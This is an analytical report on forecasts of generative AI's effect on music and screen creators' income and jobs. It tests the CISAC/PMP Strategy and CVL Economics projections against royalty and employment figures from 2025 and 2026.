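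Library music would do much worse. PMP Strategy expected spending on it to rise from €5 billion to €7.8 billion, but with AI taking 57%, music made by people would earn about €3.4 billion, a third less than in 2023. Human music on streaming services would still grow, from about €36 billion to €46 billion. The claim about routine work predicts this order, but PMP Strategy built the order into its model by assuming that concerts would stay human and that big productions would keep hiring famous composers. The forecast therefore isn't evidence for the claim.

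The 24% figure leaves out much of the income from library music, because PMP Strategy counted only music income that passes through collecting societies. That excludes flat fees for jingles, one-off payments for stock tracks and everything that session players and singers earn.

PMP Strategy's forecast for film and television did include upfront fees. It put 21% of creators' income at risk in 2028, or €4.5 billion. Most of this loss would come from producers using AI tools to spend less on people, not from films made entirely by AI. Directors and screenwriters would lose 15% to 20% of their income. Translators and adapters, who write the scripts for dubbing and subtitles, would lose 56%.

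### The assumptions behind the 24%

The cannibalisation rates are judgements that PMP Strategy based on interviews with about 50 people and on workshops with collecting societies and other experts. The interviewee list includes 21 collecting societies, as well as technology companies such as Microsoft and YouTube, but not Suno or Udio.

The forecast loss changes in proportion to these rates. If AI took 10% of digital royalties instead of 30%, the total loss would be €2.4 billion, or 15%.

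Music streaming accounts for only €0.9 billion of the loss. Most of the remaining digital loss, a little over €1 billion, comes from social media, video streaming and games. The figures imply that AI would take about half of composers' royalties from these sources. That is a much bolder assumption than the 20% for music streaming, and there seem to be no public data to test it against.

PMP Strategy also expected streaming services to put AI tracks in their playlists, since royalty-free music would raise their margins. Deezer instead keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Other services might still promote AI tracks to raise their margins.

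The forecast is based on "current conditions", in which AI companies pay creators nothing. Some rights holders have since licensed their music to Suno and Udio, so licence income could offset part of the loss. Nobody has published how much of that income reaches songwriters.

### What 300 executives expected

The jobs forecast comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). Four groups commissioned it: the Animation Guild (a union), the Concept Art Association, the National Cartoonists Society Foundation and the Human Artistry Campaign (an alliance that campaigns on AI).

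CVL Economics, a consulting firm, surveyed 300 executives and managers in six American entertainment industries in November and December 2023. It asked whether they expected AI to consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years, and which roles and what percentage of jobs this would affect. It used the answers to score each industry and combined the scores with employment data.

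| Industry | Payroll jobs in 2023 | Jobs "disrupted" by 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% |
| All six industries | about 1.27 million | 203,800 | 16.1% |

CVL Economics says the figure for music is low because fewer music firms had adopted AI. But the estimates cover only payroll jobs, so they miss most of the people who do routine music work.

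A job is "disrupted" if AI affects enough of its tasks for the employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merges the jobs of a sound editor, a sound designer and a mixer into one, three jobs are disrupted and two are lost. If the studio instead keeps all three people in new roles, the three jobs still count as disrupted, but none is lost. The estimate also leaves out new jobs, although 94% of the respondents expected AI to create new roles or titles.

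Three-quarters of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, but only a quarter of the firms had an AI programme in place. At least half of the respondents were therefore reporting effects from tools their firm hadn't formally introduced, which casts some doubt on the survey's other answers. Staff may have been using ChatGPT on their own initiative, or some managers may have answered loosely.

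### How "at risk" became "lost"

In December 2024, CISAC's press release *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* described the 24% as revenue "at risk of loss". In its 2025 report on royalties, CISAC wrote that AI was expected to end up "slashing creator revenues by 24%". In the same passage, it put AI music at €40 billion by 2028, but PMP Strategy's figure for 2028 is €16 billion, and €40 billion is its total for five years.

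CISAC says its purpose was "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring" to AI companies. It wants governments to make those companies pay, and a loss that is certain supports that demand better than one that is only possible.

In November 2026, the trade magazine MusikWoche described the study as a warning of billions in losses for authors. Readers would probably take that to mean a fall from today's income, but the forecast was about growth that creators might miss.

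In its report, CVL Economics describes the same jobs as "disrupted", "displaced" and "adversely affected", and explains only in the conclusion that 204,000 disrupted jobs don't necessarily mean 204,000 lost ones. A journalist who read only the summary could easily report the figure as job cuts.

### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What has happened |
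|---|---|---|
| AI's share of streaming revenue | About 5% in 2025, 20% in 2028 | 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025, 1% to 3% now |
| Paying users of each large song generator | 6 million in 2028 | Suno had over 2 million by February 2026 |
| AI's share of music-library revenue | About 60% in 2028 | No published figure found |
| Film, television and animation jobs disrupted | 118,500 by 2026 | Film and video production alone lost 47,600 jobs from February 2024 to February 2026, mostly for other reasons |

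AI's share of music streaming is well below the forecast. Steady growth from 5% to 20% would put AI at about 8% of revenue in 2026, but its share of streams on Deezer is less than half that, even before removing fake plays. The gap is large, although streams and revenue are different measures.

The forecast for the tools looks much better. PMP Strategy assumed that four large generators would each have 60 million users, a tenth of them paying. To match that, Suno would have to triple its subscribers in under three years, which is plausible. The number of people paying to make AI music is evidently growing faster than the number choosing to stream it.

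PMP Strategy expected the heaviest losses in music libraries, but without their accounts the 60% is as untested as it was in 2024.

CVL Economics' forecast for film was close mostly by luck. It predicted a loss of 21.4%, and the 47,600 lost jobs are 20% of the February 2024 total, but AI wasn't the main cause of those losses. Counting from October 2023, during the actors' strike, gives a fall of only 9%. The forecast also covered an industry more than twice as large, and the payroll figures can't show jobs that employers merged or renamed.

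### Which tasks the executives ranked first

CVL Economics also asked what AI would be able to do within three years. The answers rank AI's expected abilities, not jobs at risk. The right-hand column below uses evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Task | Executives who expected AI to do it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | 47% | Some AI video tools generate sound, but there are no figures for lost work |
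| 3D assets | 47% | Hardly any evidence of lost work |
| Realistic voices | 46% | Common in test recordings and staff training, rare in lead roles |
| Foreign-language dubbing | 44% | Automatic on YouTube, but Amazon withdrew AI dubs of anime after complaints |
| Editing, mixing and mastering music | 39% | Over a third of the creators Sonarworks surveyed use AI for mixing |
| Writing music or lyrics | 38% | Song generators do both |
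| Performing music and vocals | 34% | A song with an AI singer reached number one in South Korea |
| Film and television scripts | 31% | Little evidence of replaced screenwriters |

The differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large for that. The executives were roughly right about voices and dubbing. They underestimated musical performance, probably because they answered in late 2023, a few months before Suno released its improved version 3.

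Few executives expected AI to write scripts, but technical difficulty hardly explains this, since ChatGPT could already write rough dialogue. Some executives may have been thinking of the writers' strike, which had ended only weeks earlier with a contract that limits studios' use of AI. If so, the low ranking reflects the union's bargaining power and may not apply to scripts for corporate videos.

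Among the 60 music executives, 55% expected AI to displace sound designers, and about a third expected it to displace songwriters and composers. That order fits the idea that AI displaces technical workers first, but it fits less well with advertising, where composers lost work early.

### Royalties are still rising

The royalties that PMP Strategy thought AI would erode have kept growing. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that societies collected about €15.5 billion in 2025 for creators of all kinds, a record and 11.3% more than in 2024. However, about 52% of the increase came from CISAC counting the Mechanical Licensing Collective for the first time. This American body collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming and download services. Without it, royalties grew by about 5.4%, down from 6.6% the year before.

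Music's part of the 2025 total was about €14.0 billion, judging by the share that came from television and radio. Without the new member, it was about €13.2 billion, the same as PMP Strategy's forecast for 2025 without AI. AI may still have cost songwriters some income. Royalties were above the no-AI forecast in 2024, at €12.59 billion against €12.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. Growth then slowed, which a weaker dollar or AI could partly explain. But any loss so far is too small to see in the total.

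The breakdown by source doesn't match the forecast either. PMP Strategy expected AI to harm digital royalties most, but they grew by about 12% in 2025, even excluding the new member. Royalties from concerts and background music rose 7.7%. Only royalties from television and radio fell, by about 3%. CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) had reported their return to growth in 2024. AI background music could have contributed to the fall, as could viewers leaving for streaming services.

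National figures are similar. *Direitos autorais batem recorde no Brasil* (Pacilio, 2026) reports record collections of R$2.1 billion in Brazil. The Brazilian society UBC paid out more than R$1 billion for the first time, mainly because of streaming. The Australian and New Zealand society APRA AMCOS (2026) announced "record-breaking results" for 2025–26, the only figures here that run into 2026.

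The French society SACD, which represents authors in theatre, film and television, paid out a record amount in 2025, but its collections fell because audiovisual income declined, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026). Societies pay out money some time after they collect it, so payouts can reach a record in a year when collections fall.

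### Why composers can lose work in a record year

Flat fees explain much of the difference between record-high royalties and composers' accounts of disappearing work, because collecting societies don't handle those fees. Suppose a composer earns €30,000 a year in fees from advertising agencies and €5,000 in royalties. If agencies halve their orders and her royalties rise 5%, her income falls 42%, from €35,000 to €20,250, while her society reports growth.

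Even music that does earn royalties can be displaced without lowering the total. Broadcasters usually buy a blanket licence, a single fee for everything in a society's catalogue, and the society divides the fee among the works they play. Suppose a channel pays €1 million a year, and library tracks fill 30% of its music time and songs the rest. It then replaces half of the library tracks with generated ones, for which no society member claims royalties. If every minute counts equally, the money changes hands like this:

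| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library composers | €300,000 | €176,000 | −41% |
| Songwriters | €700,000 | €824,000 | +18% |
| Total | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | 0% |

The channel may later demand a lower fee because it plays less of the catalogue, but the total would not fall until then. Meanwhile, songwriters gain as library composers are displaced, and the society's annual report shows nothing unusual. A society could reveal the shift by publishing separate payments for library music and songs, which the headline totals combine.
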